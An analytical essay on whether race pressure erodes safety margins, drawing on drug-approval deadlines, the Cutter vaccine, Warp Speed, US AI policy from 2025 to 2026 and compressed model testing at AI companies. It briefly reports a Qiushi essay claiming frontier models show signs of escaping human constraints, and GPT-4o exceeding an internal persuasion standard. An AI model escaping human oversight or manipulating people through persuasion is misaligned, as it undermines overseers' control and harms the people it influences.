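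The structural-genomics groups were also faster. They took an average of 0.6 years from collecting their data to depositing a structure, against 1.7 years for other scientists, and their structures were of higher quality on average. Their proteins were simpler, which explains some of this. But they also saved time by usually not writing a paper, which did not make the structures any worse.

Hill and Stein then ran an experiment that tested the effect of belief more directly. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project, and told some that a rival team was almost certainly working on it and others that one almost certainly was not. Those who expected a rival planned to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others. They also planned slightly fewer checks, scoring 3.4% lower on a list that included repeating key experiments and reviewing the analysis. The difference was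 between 5% and 10% for repeating the main experiment and running additional ones.

Believing in a rival therefore changed people's plans even though the rival was imaginary. The effect on time was ten times the effect on checks, so most of the haste came from something other than dropping the checks on the list. The answers were hypothetical, and only about one in ten of the scientists Hill and Stein contacted replied. A larger survey of 8,237 researchers across several sciences gave broadly similar results.

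The prize for coming first does not have to be enormous to have this effect. A companion study, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025), found that teams beaten to publication were less likely to publish in top journals and received 21% fewer citations, so they still kept most of the credit.

A poor protein structure also does much less harm than an exploding ship. Later teams closed about three-quarters of the quality gap by solving the same proteins again, at roughly $120,000 each. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971. The study shows that competition can lower quality, but not how people behave when a mistake would kill someone and nobody could repeat the experiment.

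### Drugs approved just before a deadline

In 1992 Congress let the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge companies for reviewing new drugs, and in return the agency accepted deadlines. It had to finish 90% of reviews on time or risk losing money that paid for its staff. Once a review was late, the agency had much less reason to hurry.

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that drug approvals clustered just before the deadlines. For priority drugs, which had a six-month deadline, a drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month the rate had fallen about twelvefold. There was no such peak before 1992. When the deadline for ordinary drugs moved from 12 months to ten, the peak moved too, which is strong evidence that the deadline caused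 it.

The evidence about safety is more contested. An earlier study by Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, published in *The New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008, compared drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. The near-deadline drugs had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of getting a new black-box warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label.

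The FDA found mistakes in the data, and its staff published a reply challenging the result. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, Carpenter acknowledged the mistakes but said the FDA's own records also contained errors and the conclusion still held. In the corrected figures, 15% of the 88 drugs approved shortly before their deadlines later had severe safety problems. That is only about 13 drugs, so reclassifying a few could noticeably change the result.

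The 2012 study covered 337 drugs and found similar results. Near-deadline drugs had 3.27 times the odds of other drugs of receiving a new black-box warning, and 6.92 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. If 4% of other drugs later received such a warning, about 12% of near-deadline drugs would. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that review suffers most in its final stages, when officials settle the wording of the label and plan how to manage the risks.

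Other researchers disagree about whether drugs approved close to the FDA's deadline have more safety problems. *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) describes a study in the medical journal JAMA of 222 drugs approved between 2001 and 2010. Drugs approved near the deadline had more safety events, but only three of the study's 123 events were withdrawals, and the rest were warnings and safety notices. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, described another study of more than 200 drugs, in which closeness to the deadline did not predict withdrawals or boxed warnings. That study included only 11 withdrawals and 30 new warnings, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

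Reviewers might also settle the easy cases early and leave the difficult ones until the deadline. Drugs approved near the deadline would then be riskier even if nobody had rushed. Carpenter and colleagues tried to account for this by adjusting for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience, but they could not observe everything that made a reviewer hesitate.

### The December rush

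Regulators also hurry when no rule tells them to. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) examined drug approvals in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. It found that 18.6% came in December, more than twice the average for other months. Approvals also rose at the end of each month, and American approvals rose in the week before Thanksgiving. An official target would have produced a rush in September, when the FDA's financial year ends. Cohen, Gurun and Li think reviewers like to finish pending work before a new year or a holiday.

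Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of side effects than comparable drugs approved in other months. The difference was clearly statistically significant in the European data, but only just met a looser standard in the American data. December drugs also had more reports in years when more of the approvals fell in December, as one would expect if overloaded reviewers were less careful.

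The timing of applications probably does not explain the side effects. To check whether companies were submitting doubtful drugs early in the year so that a tired reviewer would reach them in December, Cohen and colleagues worked out when each American drug would have won approval if its review had taken exactly the standard time. Drugs due in December had no more reports of side effects than others. December drugs were not unusually novel either.

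The study's estimate of deaths is much less secure. It multiplies 77 December drugs a year by about 1,200 reports per drug, counts 20% of the total as excess, and assumes that 7.6% of the excess reports involve a death. This gives about 1,400 deaths a year, and other assumptions raise it to 9,000. But a report names a suspected drug without proving that it caused the death. The 20% is also the excess for a typical drug, whereas a few widely used drugs could account for most of the reports.

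Cohen and colleagues add that quicker approval might do more good than harm if regulators are usually too cautious, because patients get useful drugs sooner. That would be a reason to relax the standard all year, since patients don't benefit from the standard being relaxed only in December.

No rival was close behind these reviewers. If the findings are right, a date on the calendar is enough to weaken a review.

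### The Cutter vaccine

Two American vaccine programmes, 65 years apart, show how much the arrangements around a hurried project matter. Both were meant to stop an epidemic, and both began large-scale production before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked.

The first was Jonas Salk's polio vaccine. A trial involving about 1.8 million children began in 1954, and the charity that organised it ordered $9 million worth of vaccine before the results came in. On 12 April 1955 the investigators announced that the vaccine worked. The government licensed it that day, after its advisers had met for about two and a half hours.

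Salk's method used formaldehyde to kill the virus. He believed that the amount of live virus fell by the same proportion in each equal period of time, which would let makers calculate how long to treat it. If a dose started with 10 million live particles and the number fell tenfold every 12 hours, one live particle would remain after three and a half days. After six and a half days, there would be one per million doses.

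The calculation fails if some of the virus sits inside clumps that the formaldehyde cannot penetrate. If the clumps protect one particle in a billion, one dose in a hundred will still contain live virus, however long the treatment lasts. At Cutter Laboratories in California, the filters probably left debris in the virus fluid, and clumps formed while the fluid stood in storage.

The safety tests were too small to catch this reliably. In the same example, testers who checked 50 doses would find nothing 61% of the time. The licensing rules were also weaker than the rules for the trial, when three laboratories tested each batch and manufacturers had to produce several clean batches in a row. Cutter had found live virus in some of its batches and thrown them away, but it did not have to tell the government. The trial had not tested Cutter's vaccine, because other companies had supplied the doses.

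Bernice Eddy, a scientist at the government's laboratory, saw Cutter vaccine paralyse monkeys in 1954. She told her superior, but the warning did not reach the advisers who recommended licensing the vaccine.

About 120,000 doses of Cutter's vaccine contained live virus. Epidemiologists traced 260 cases of polio to it: 94 in people who had received the vaccine, 126 in their families and 40 in their communities. The disease paralysed 192 people and killed ten. The government had Cutter's vaccine withdrawn on 27 April, 15 days after licensing it, and briefly suspended the whole programme in May while it tightened the tests.

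### Operation Warp Speed

The second programme was Operation Warp Speed, which the US government announced in May 2020 to produce COVID-19 vaccines. Companies normally finish small safety trials before starting a large one, and often wait for the large trial's results before paying for large-scale production, because most candidates fail. Warp Speed overlapped these stages. Moderna began its first trial in March, its second in May and its 30,000-person trial on 27 July, while researchers were still following people in the earlier ones. Factories made doses while the trials ran.

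The government took on most of this risk. It spent more than $10 billion on several vaccines, knowing some would fail, and bought doses it might have to throw away. Pfizer, however, took no development money from the programme and paid for its own trials. Its $1.95 billion contract for 100 million doses depended on the FDA authorising the vaccine.

The large trials kept their usual design. Tens of thousands of volunteers received either the vaccine or a placebo without knowing which, and independent boards watched for harm. In June the FDA said that a vaccine should prevent at least 50% of cases, with the lower end of the confidence interval above 30%. In October it added that at least half the participants should have two months of follow-up after their last dose. Most known serious vaccine reactions begin within six weeks.

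These trials finished quickly partly because the epidemic was so bad. Each one ended after a set number of cases, not on a set date. A trial that needs 150 cases takes less than a month if 1% of a 20,000-person placebo group fall ill each month, but 15 months if only 0.05% do. Pfizer's trial reached 170 cases by November, 162 in the placebo group and eight in the vaccine group, which means the vaccine prevented about 95% of cases.

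Trials in the programme also paused when there was reason to stop. AstraZeneca paused its American trial for more than six weeks in the autumn of 2020 after a participant elsewhere developed a neurological illness, and Johnson & Johnson paused its trial for 11 days.

The hurry weakened some of the evidence. Follow-up lasted two months, less than the six the FDA wanted before full approval. In a separate AstraZeneca trial, some volunteers received half doses by mistake, probably because of extreme time pressure, according to Hill and Stein. Trials of this size also couldn't find very rare reactions. If none of 20,000 vaccinated people has a particular reaction, it could still affect one person in 6,700. In April 2021 the authorities paused use of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after six cases of a rare clotting disorder among nearly 7 million people.

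The safeguards also did harm by delaying vaccination. Pfizer applied for authorisation on 20 November and received it on 11 December, and about 40,000 Americans died of COVID-19 in between. A faster decision could have saved only a small fraction of them, because few doses were ready and protection takes weeks to develop. But people who argue that delay leads to deaths are right to count the ones a faster decision could have prevented.

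### Money, refusal and a fixed test

Paying in advance removes one reason to skip a test, because waiting for results delays a company by months if it hasn't built its factory, and by much less if the factory is already running. The polio charity paid in advance in 1955, but that was not enough to prevent an accident. A sponsor that has spent billions may also be more reluctant to hear that the product failed, so somebody else needs the power to reject it.

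In 2020 the FDA and its inspectors had that power. In early 2021 contamination at a Baltimore factory run by Emergent BioSolutions ruined up to 15 million doses' worth of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. Quality checks caught it, and the FDA had not yet cleared the factory to supply the public. Haste may well have contributed to the contamination, as it did to the failure at Cutter that paralysed children, but this time the result was wasted vaccine.

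The test also has to cover what the public will receive. The 1954 trial was enormous, but it could not reveal a fault in a Cutter batch that nobody in the trial had received. In 2020 the FDA published its main standards before the large trials produced results, so a company could not choose an easier standard after seeing its data. The two-month rule came later, but still before anyone outside the monitoring boards knew whether the vaccines worked.

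Warp Speed is also a hand-picked case, and people remember it because it succeeded. The vaccines built on years of research into other coronaviruses, and the FDA already had rules developed partly because of the Cutter incident. A vaccine trial can also count cases of disease, but nobody can run a controlled trial of a rare AI catastrophe, so a fixed test would be harder to design for frontier AI.

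### Speed rhetoric during the pandemic

The drug studies measure deadlines, and Hill and Stein measure competition and the belief that a rival exists. None of the statistical studies measures speed rhetoric. Hill and Stein's experiment supports the second step of the chain, from belief to decision, and gives some support to the third, but it provides no evidence on whether speeches create the belief.

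Warp Speed is more informative about rhetoric, because its name alone celebrated speed. Peter Marks, the FDA official in charge of vaccines, came up with the name, but he also said he would resign if the government pushed through an unproven vaccine.

President Trump wanted a vaccine before the election on 3 November, and the two-month rule made that practically impossible. The White House delayed the FDA's guidance, so on 6 October the agency published the requirement in papers for its outside advisers. Trump called it a "political hit job", but the FDA kept the rule.

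Talk of speed had made the public suspicious, which gave the companies a commercial reason to support the FDA and keep the safeguards. In a poll by the news site STAT and Harris that August, 78% of Americans worried that politics was driving vaccine approval more than science, and a vaccine that people refused to take would be worth little. In September, nine chief executives promised not to seek approval until large trials had shown that their vaccines were safe and effective.

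Russia had more openly presented vaccine development as a race. In August 2020 it approved a vaccine named Sputnik V, after the satellite, when only 76 people had taken part in its published early trials. Russia did not wait for a large trial, which American officials had refused to give up, but the vaccine still seems to have worked. When the large trial was done, the reported efficacy was 91.6%, although outside scientists questioned the data.

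## From slogan to government policy

The FDA's written standards, not the name "Warp Speed," determined what the vaccine makers had to prove. A slogan can have more effect when officials write it into the standards themselves. In the United States, officials put the idea of an AI race into an action plan, an executive order and a military memo between July 2025 and January 2026. None of these documents can directly make a company skip a test, so their effect on safety depends mostly on what officials stop asking for.

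### The repeal of January 2025

President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers to share safety test results with the government before releasing systems that posed risks to national security, the economy, or public health or safety, according to Reuters' *Trump revokes Biden executive order on addressing AI risks* (2025). This requirement provided a safety margin by giving the government early warning. President Trump's repeal ended the government's right to that warning, although companies could still test as much as they liked.

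Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 as part of a bulk repeal, where it was item (ggg), the 59th on the list, according to the legal reference site Counsel Stack. He gave his reasons three days later in another order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). The new order required agencies to find and undo what they had done under Biden's order, and made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It does not contain the words "race" or "China".

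The accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (White House, 2025), appeals to competition by claiming that Biden's requirements threatened American technological leadership. It also presents the repeal as fulfilling a promise, which the Republican platform of July 2024 had made in the name of free speech and "human flourishing". Some supporters emphasized speed more. The Washington Times (2025) quoted Bob Gourley, a former chief technology officer of the Defense Intelligence Agency, who mocked "AI doomers & decels" (people who want to decelerate) and said that most of AI's problems called for faster innovation.

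The idea of an AI race is therefore a weak explanation for the repeal. It became more prominent afterwards. Six months later, White House officials described the January order as calling for America to keep its dominance "in this global race", a phrase that is not in the order.

### Vance in Paris

On 11 February 2025 Vice President JD Vance addressed an international AI summit in Paris. The first summit in the series, held in Britain in 2023, had been about AI safety. Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" instead, and that such conferences were often "too risk-averse", according to The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*. He also came close to praising risk itself, warning that a new industrial revolution would never happen if overregulation "deters innovators from taking the risks necessary to advance the ball".

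Vance's best-known line was "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". The Washington Times (2025) also quoted his next sentence, in which he said it would be won by building power plants and chip factories. That is a claim about investment, and a country can build power plants without dropping any tests of AI models. Vance also accused foreign adversaries of stealing AI and using it for surveillance and propaganda, and promised to block them, according to Grabien's transcript, *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*. These accusations are a better reason to protect the technology than to develop it faster.

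More than 60 countries, including China, signed the summit's declaration on safe and trustworthy AI. The United States and Britain did not. An Associated Press story, *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (Los Angeles Times, 2025), called the United States "the glaring outlier". The declaration was not binding, so refusing to sign it removed no safeguard.

The speech's language reappeared in later documents. Vance said that restricting AI would mean "paralyzing" a very promising technology. The July action plan quotes this and gives it as the reason Trump rescinded Biden's policies "on day one". In December, ten months after the speech, Trump wrote in an executive order that Biden had tried to "paralyze this industry". But Vance spoke three weeks after Trump rescinded Biden's policies. The argument may be older than the speech, but the plan's quotation is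 not evidence that it caused the decision.

### The action plan

*Winning the Race* is the cover title of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). Its introduction says the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI and compares this with the space race. The Hill found that outside observers generally thought the administration was not exaggerating. One of those it quoted worked for Wedbush Securities, which, as an investment firm, is not a neutral judge of an investment boom.

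The plan recommends that federal agencies find and remove rules that needlessly hinder AI, and that they consider a state's AI laws when giving that state money. It also recommends that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, review all the investigations it opened under Biden and seek changes to past orders and settlements that "unduly burden AI innovation". This last recommendation probably comes closest to removing an existing safeguard, because a settlement binds a particular company to particular conduct. The stated reason for all these recommendations is that American companies must be free of red tape for the country to keep its global leadership.

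China isn't named in that passage, but in the chapter on infrastructure, officials contrast its fast-growing electricity grid with America's stagnant one. They use the race there as a reason to build power stations and shorten environmental reviews, which may harm rivers or air quality but does not make an AI model less safe.

The same plan also calls for more safety work. It proposes that the government evaluate whether frontier models can help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It also proposes a research programme on understanding and controlling AI systems, because developers often cannot explain their systems' behaviour. Laboratories that receive federal money would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their customers, and the plan calls for enforcement rather than voluntary promises.

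Officials even used the race to justify some of this safety work. They argued that dangers in American models should be studied early because foreign adversaries will soon have models with the same dangers. They also blamed the slow adoption of AI in fields such as health care partly on distrust and a lack of clear standards for managing risk. If they are right, some safety work speeds AI up, as in the version of Armstrong's model where a team makes up the progress it loses by taking precautions.

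The plan therefore doesn't fit the claim that talk of a race simply displaces concern for safety. It does shift the duty to act from developers to the government. Biden's order compelled developers to hand over test results, while the plan has the government evaluate models "in partnership with" them. Developers can decline to take part, and those with something to hide or a launch date to meet will be the most tempted to do so.

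### The fight over state laws

Without a federal safety law, the states were the main source of binding rules. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws in a large budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July. Supporters tried again with the annual defence bill that autumn and failed, so the race frame had not persuaded Congress to block the states.

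Trump then acted alone, signing the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025) on 11 December. He wrote that the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that American companies had to be free of cumbersome regulation to win. Unlike the January 2025 order, this one explicitly uses the race as a premise.

He then made three specific complaints about state laws: 50 sets of rules are hard to comply with, especially for start-ups; some laws force developers to build in ideological bias; and some affect commerce in other states. Only the first has much to do with speed. The race with China adds urgency, but these are ordinary objections about business costs, politics and the Constitution, and they would be just as strong or weak if China had no AI industry.

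A president cannot repeal a state's law by executive order, so Trump turned to lawsuits and federal funding. He told the attorney general to set up a task force within 30 days to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the most onerous ones within 90 days. States on the list would lose access to part of a federal broadband fund, and agencies could require a state not to enforce its law as a condition of other grants. He also asked for a bill that would override conflicting state laws, except those on child safety, data centres and the states' own use of AI.

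He singled out only Colorado's law, which concerns discrimination by algorithms. He did not mention California's SB 53, signed that September, which requires the largest developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes and to report serious incidents. Laws of that kind are much more relevant to the safety margins discussed here than Colorado's is. He left officials to decide whether SB 53 counts as "onerous".

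The complaint about 50 sets of rules is reasonable, and one good national standard would probably be better than a patchwork. Trump's order directs regulators to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, but it also directs officials to attack state laws "until such a national standard exists". A company could therefore lose its state duties before it had any federal ones, and haste is the only reason to attack state laws first.

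### "Speed wins" at the Pentagon

Pete Hegseth heads the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War. On 9 January 2026 he sent its leaders a six-page AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). He began by quoting the policy of AI dominance from Trump's January 2025 order, then added that the change now under way in warfare "is a race", a statement that was not in the order.

Under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth argued that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future "and therefore speed wins". Admiral Fisher had reasoned in a similar way about battlecruisers. Hegseth then told the department that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

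In AI research, *alignment* means making a system do what its developers and users intend. Officials also use the word for agreement between offices, and Hegseth did not define it, so he may have meant that projects shouldn't wait for everyone to sign off. People who quote the sentence usually assume he meant the research sense and was accepting systems that may misbehave. That would be much more alarming than accepting fewer reviews, though either would reduce the margin of safety.

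A bigger problem is that he applied one ranking of risks to very different systems. Of the strategy's seven "Pace-Setting Projects", GenAI.mil gives commercial chatbots to the department's three million staff, while Agent Network develops AI agents to help manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out an attack. Suppose a month of testing would cut the chance of a serious fault from 4% to 2%. The testing is worthwhile if the fault would do more than 50 times as much harm as the delay. An attack on the wrong building could easily do that much harm, but a badly drafted letter would not.

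Hegseth also described the United States as already ahead, and told the military to "build on its lead". In Armstrong's model, a leader can be more cautious as its lead grows. The strategy's conclusion is the opposite, and the document includes no estimate of the lead that would let readers check that conclusion.

### What the memo measures

The reporting system that Hegseth attached to the slogan matters more than the slogan itself. He told the Chief Digital and AI Office, which runs the department's AI work, to measure "deployment velocity" and cycle time for all seven projects and report every month to the deputy secretary. Each military department, command and agency also had to name at least three projects to follow the first seven. The AI office would rank this larger group "by speed and impact" every month.

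Hegseth also asked for measurements of how much people use each system, how much it helps their missions and whether its answers are objective. Usage and mission impact would largely determine which systems received future funding. Measuring impact should reveal systems that plainly don't work. But he set no matching monthly measure of faults found, near misses or tests completed. A project leader who spends six weeks looking for a rare failure will drop in the speed ranking that month, and will have no result to report if the search finds nothing. The shuttle's flight rate created similar production pressure at NASA, though NASA did not have to publish a ranking.

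Hegseth also wanted the department to be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion in choosing suppliers. But before software can run on a military network, officials have to grant it an *authorization to operate*, which certifies its security. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a paper by a serving naval officer, puts the usual wait at three to six months or longer. Meeting the 30-day deadline would mean cutting that by at least two-thirds.

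The memo also calls for a "wartime approach to blockers". Hegseth wrote of eliminating "blockers to" data sharing, contracting, hiring, and test and evaluation. This could mean removing whatever slows testing down, but the list ends with "other policies" that hold back fielding, which suggests that he counts testing among them. In a speech three days later, reported by the department's news service, he spoke of barriers to "test and evaluation" and said "we are blowing up these barriers" (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*). The law firm Holland & Knight expects shorter timelines for testing and authorization, and friction with the safety limits that AI companies place on their products (*Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*).

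A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. Three weeks before the memo, Trump had signed a defence act that requires the Pentagon to write a security policy for AI within 180 days and to set up a team to assess AI models, with standards for performance and testing. The board can't waive those duties, but many of the detailed rules are only department policy. Courtney describes a testing manual that requires the government to test an AI system on data that the contractor did not use to train it. Without that rule, a system could score well because it had already seen the answers. Since the rule is in a manual, the board could presumably waive it.

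A list of what the board has waived would be the best evidence of the memo's effect. If the board has mostly dropped duplicate forms, the memo may have saved time and done little harm. NASA's O-ring waiver is a reason for concern, though, because it began as an exception and was renewed for flight after flight.

### What happened to the testers

The Pentagon's independent testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, checks whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. Congress created it in the 1980s because the armed services were judging their own programmes. Hegseth ordered deep cuts to it in May 2025, more than seven months before the AI memo, so the memo cannot have caused them.

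Speed was one of Hegseth's reasons for reorganizing the Pentagon's testing office. He wrote that an internal review had found redundant functions that affected the department's ability to "rapidly and effectively deploy the best systems", according to Navy CRF's *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*. He also cited efficient use of resources.

*Weapon Systems Testing* (GAO, 2026), a later report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, shows how far the testing office shrank. Authorized civilian posts fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then recovered to 45 by January 2026. The testing office oversaw 265 programmes in the 2024 financial year and 173 in 2025, but the number of programmes per civilian post still rose from 3.0 to about 3.8. The number per tester is higher because some posts are administrative.

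Staff told GAO that they had been given too many programmes, or ones outside their expertise, and that weapons were now more likely to have undocumented faults when they reached troops. After the cuts, the Pentagon also stopped the office's work with an outside research institute (CBS News, *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank*), and testers had trouble accessing their own data for about two months. GAO did find that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes.

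The office has the least oversight of the weapons programmes that move fastest. In February 2026 it was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route that skips many of the usual steps, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in 2024 to expand this work (Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, 2026). Some staff worried that the services might choose the fast track to avoid tests.

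Two senior Biden-era Pentagon officials defended the office in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, and one called it "a truth-teller". In a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026) in August, lawmakers complained that Hegseth had still not given Congress any analysis to justify the cuts. These critics are mostly Hegseth's political opponents, so GAO's figures deserve more weight than their criticism.

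This is good evidence that the Pentagon weakened a safeguard and gave speed as a reason, but it is not evidence that an AI system has caused an accident as a result. GAO looked at weapons in general, most of which are ships, aircraft and missiles.

### What slow approval costs

The memo's defenders have a serious argument. Emil Michael, who heads research and engineering at the Pentagon, said that the department had historically failed to use AI to its full potential and that "speed defines victory in the AI era", according to GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Delay does matter when the technology changes every few months, though the slogan adds little to that argument. American models have been ahead of Chinese ones by an average of seven months. If the US military takes six months to authorize a model and China's forces get theirs at once,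 the US military loses nearly all of that lead.

A good part of the wait also does nothing for safety. Courtney notes that after the Air Force has certified a model, the Navy can require the whole process again, because the services don't share standards of evidence. The Army may need a separate authorization for each place where it uses the same software. Ending this repetition would save months without removing a useful test.

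Courtney proposes a standing approval process with levels of scrutiny that depend on the risk, and he criticises the Barrier Removal Board for dealing with problems one at a time after they arise. His proposal seems better than a general instruction to accept more risk, because it would let the chatbot through quickly and hold back the battle-management agent.

Some of the acceleration also came before the memo. GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 and had more than 800,000 users by 9 January, the day Hegseth signed the memo. In April, Courtney was still describing waits of three to six months. The strategy may have endorsed a change already under way in office software, while the harder approvals were slow to follow.

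### The government that stopped a release

Despite its rhetoric, the same administration moved to oversee AI releases in June 2026. Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading AI models up to 30 days before their release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that this amounts to licensing in practice, even though the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

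Biden's order asked for test results but gave officials no power to hold a model back. Trump called the order dangerous government control and repealed it. Seventeen months later, his administration went further than the order had allowed and took two finished products off the market for 19 days.

One explanation is that thinking of AI as a race can lead officials to favor restraint when they believe a rival might exploit a danger. Export controls exist to keep technology out of foreign hands, and an official who thinks of AI as a weapon has reason to ask who can get it. Another explanation is that the models had changed, and that officials who are shown a frightening capability respond to it whatever they said the year before. Both explanations suggest that a government that talks about winning will not always choose speed.

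It is hard to tell how much safety the new system adds. The Information reported in November that the government would not disclose how the system works (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Everyone knows what a duty to report requires, but a secret and partly voluntary arrangement can be stricter for one company than for another, and officials can drop it without telling anyone.

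The early access could also give the Pentagon more time to test models. If military testers started 30 days before a model's release and continued for 30 days after it, they would have up to 60 days and could still meet Hegseth's deadline.

### Faster laws in China

China already regulates its AI companies, but American officials often argue as if regulation would handicap only the United States. Since August 2023, Chinese companies have had to register many public chatbots with the authorities and assess their security, although the checks largely concern political content.

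On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for AI's whole life cycle, according to *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* on the Chinese news site ifeng. That month *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted on LessWrong, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

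These are promises and an essay, and a planning agency's announcement does not show what a law will require or whether officials will enforce it against a favoured company. China is also competing, and in October its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*). But Beijing has at least said that safety rules should come quickly, while Trump's December order treats most regulation as a delay.

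Supporters of the American approach could answer that China is behind, and that its rules may be one reason. Its shortage of advanced chips is a more obvious reason. If Chinese companies soon face life-cycle safety standards, Americans will no longer be able to argue against a testing rule by saying that China has none.

### Counting the word "race"

A simple count shows how the language of the binding American documents changed over a year:

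| Document | "Race" | "Dominance" | "China" | "Safety" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order after the repeal, January 2025 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Order on state laws, December 2025 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Pentagon AI strategy, January 2026 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The only use of "safety" is in "child safety", one of the subjects on which Trump was willing to leave state laws alone. Word counts are a crude measure, and Hegseth does ask for "secure" systems. None of the three mentions China. The first mentions no rival, and the other two refer only to "adversaries" or "the enemy", so nobody has to say how far behind the rival is.

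Three documents cannot establish a trend. The CSET study *Mainframes* examined more than 4,000 English-language articles about AI from 2012 to 2019, and found that the number describing AI as a competition grew while their share of all AI articles shrank. Headlines about an arms race were therefore less typical than they seemed, at least in the press before the present boom.

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe's *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019) came close to testing whether describing AI development as a race changes what people will accept. Their 2018 survey told all 2,000 American respondents that an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some then read an article urging the United States to stay ahead, and others read one warning that the race could lead to a catastrophic war. The call to stay ahead made little difference to respondents' views. The warning, which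 quoted Elon Musk, reduced support for spending more on military AI.

People's views on military spending were also almost unrelated to their views on working with China on issues such as common safety standards, and many favoured both. This suggests that voters don't necessarily see a race as a reason to give up on safety. But every participant had read about an arms race, so the experiment couldn't measure the effect of that framing. Zhang and Dafoe also didn't ask about testing rules for companies. A direct test would be to ask two groups about the same safety law and mention a race with China to only one.

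## Inside the companies: release dates, testing time and conditional promises

Pete Hegseth can rank military projects by speed, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly decide for themselves how long to test a model before selling it. Their safety margins include testing time, systems that monitor models, and written promises to stop under certain conditions. If a company cuts back on any of these, competition may or may not be the reason, and even if it is, that does not show that praise of speed had any effect.

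### Testing time from GPT-4 to Astra

OpenAI gave testers about six months with GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. For GPT-4o, in May 2024, it squeezed the main safety tests into one week, according to a Washington Post report that July. Managers had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch was stressful.

OpenAI released GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI's executives had wanted to launch before Google, and that a fuller analysis after the launch found the model had exceeded the company's internal standard for persuasion. If these reports are right, OpenAI accepted a smaller safety margin because of a competitor. But the pressure came from competing with Google for a day's publicity and had little to do with speeches about China.

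In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to run tests that had once taken months. Some testers of its o3 model had less than a week. The newspaper's sources blamed competition with three other American companies, Google, Meta and xAI. One tester gave a slightly different reason, which could apply even to a company without rivals: "because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster".

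A person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. Suppose testers take 60 days on average to find a fault, with the same chance of finding it each day. They would have a 95% chance of finding it in six months, but only an 11% chance in a week. If automation made them ten times as fast, the chance in a week would rise to 69%.

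Part of OpenAI's defence was that it had automated testing. Days after the story, it wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that automated tests could keep up with a "faster cadence" of model improvements, while experts would still do "deep dives". This is a reasonable answer for known dangers, since a machine can repeat a known test thousands of times, but it is less convincing for dangers that nobody has yet thought to test for. In the same update, OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework, to be handled through other rules, because it had decided to track only risks that met stricter criteria.

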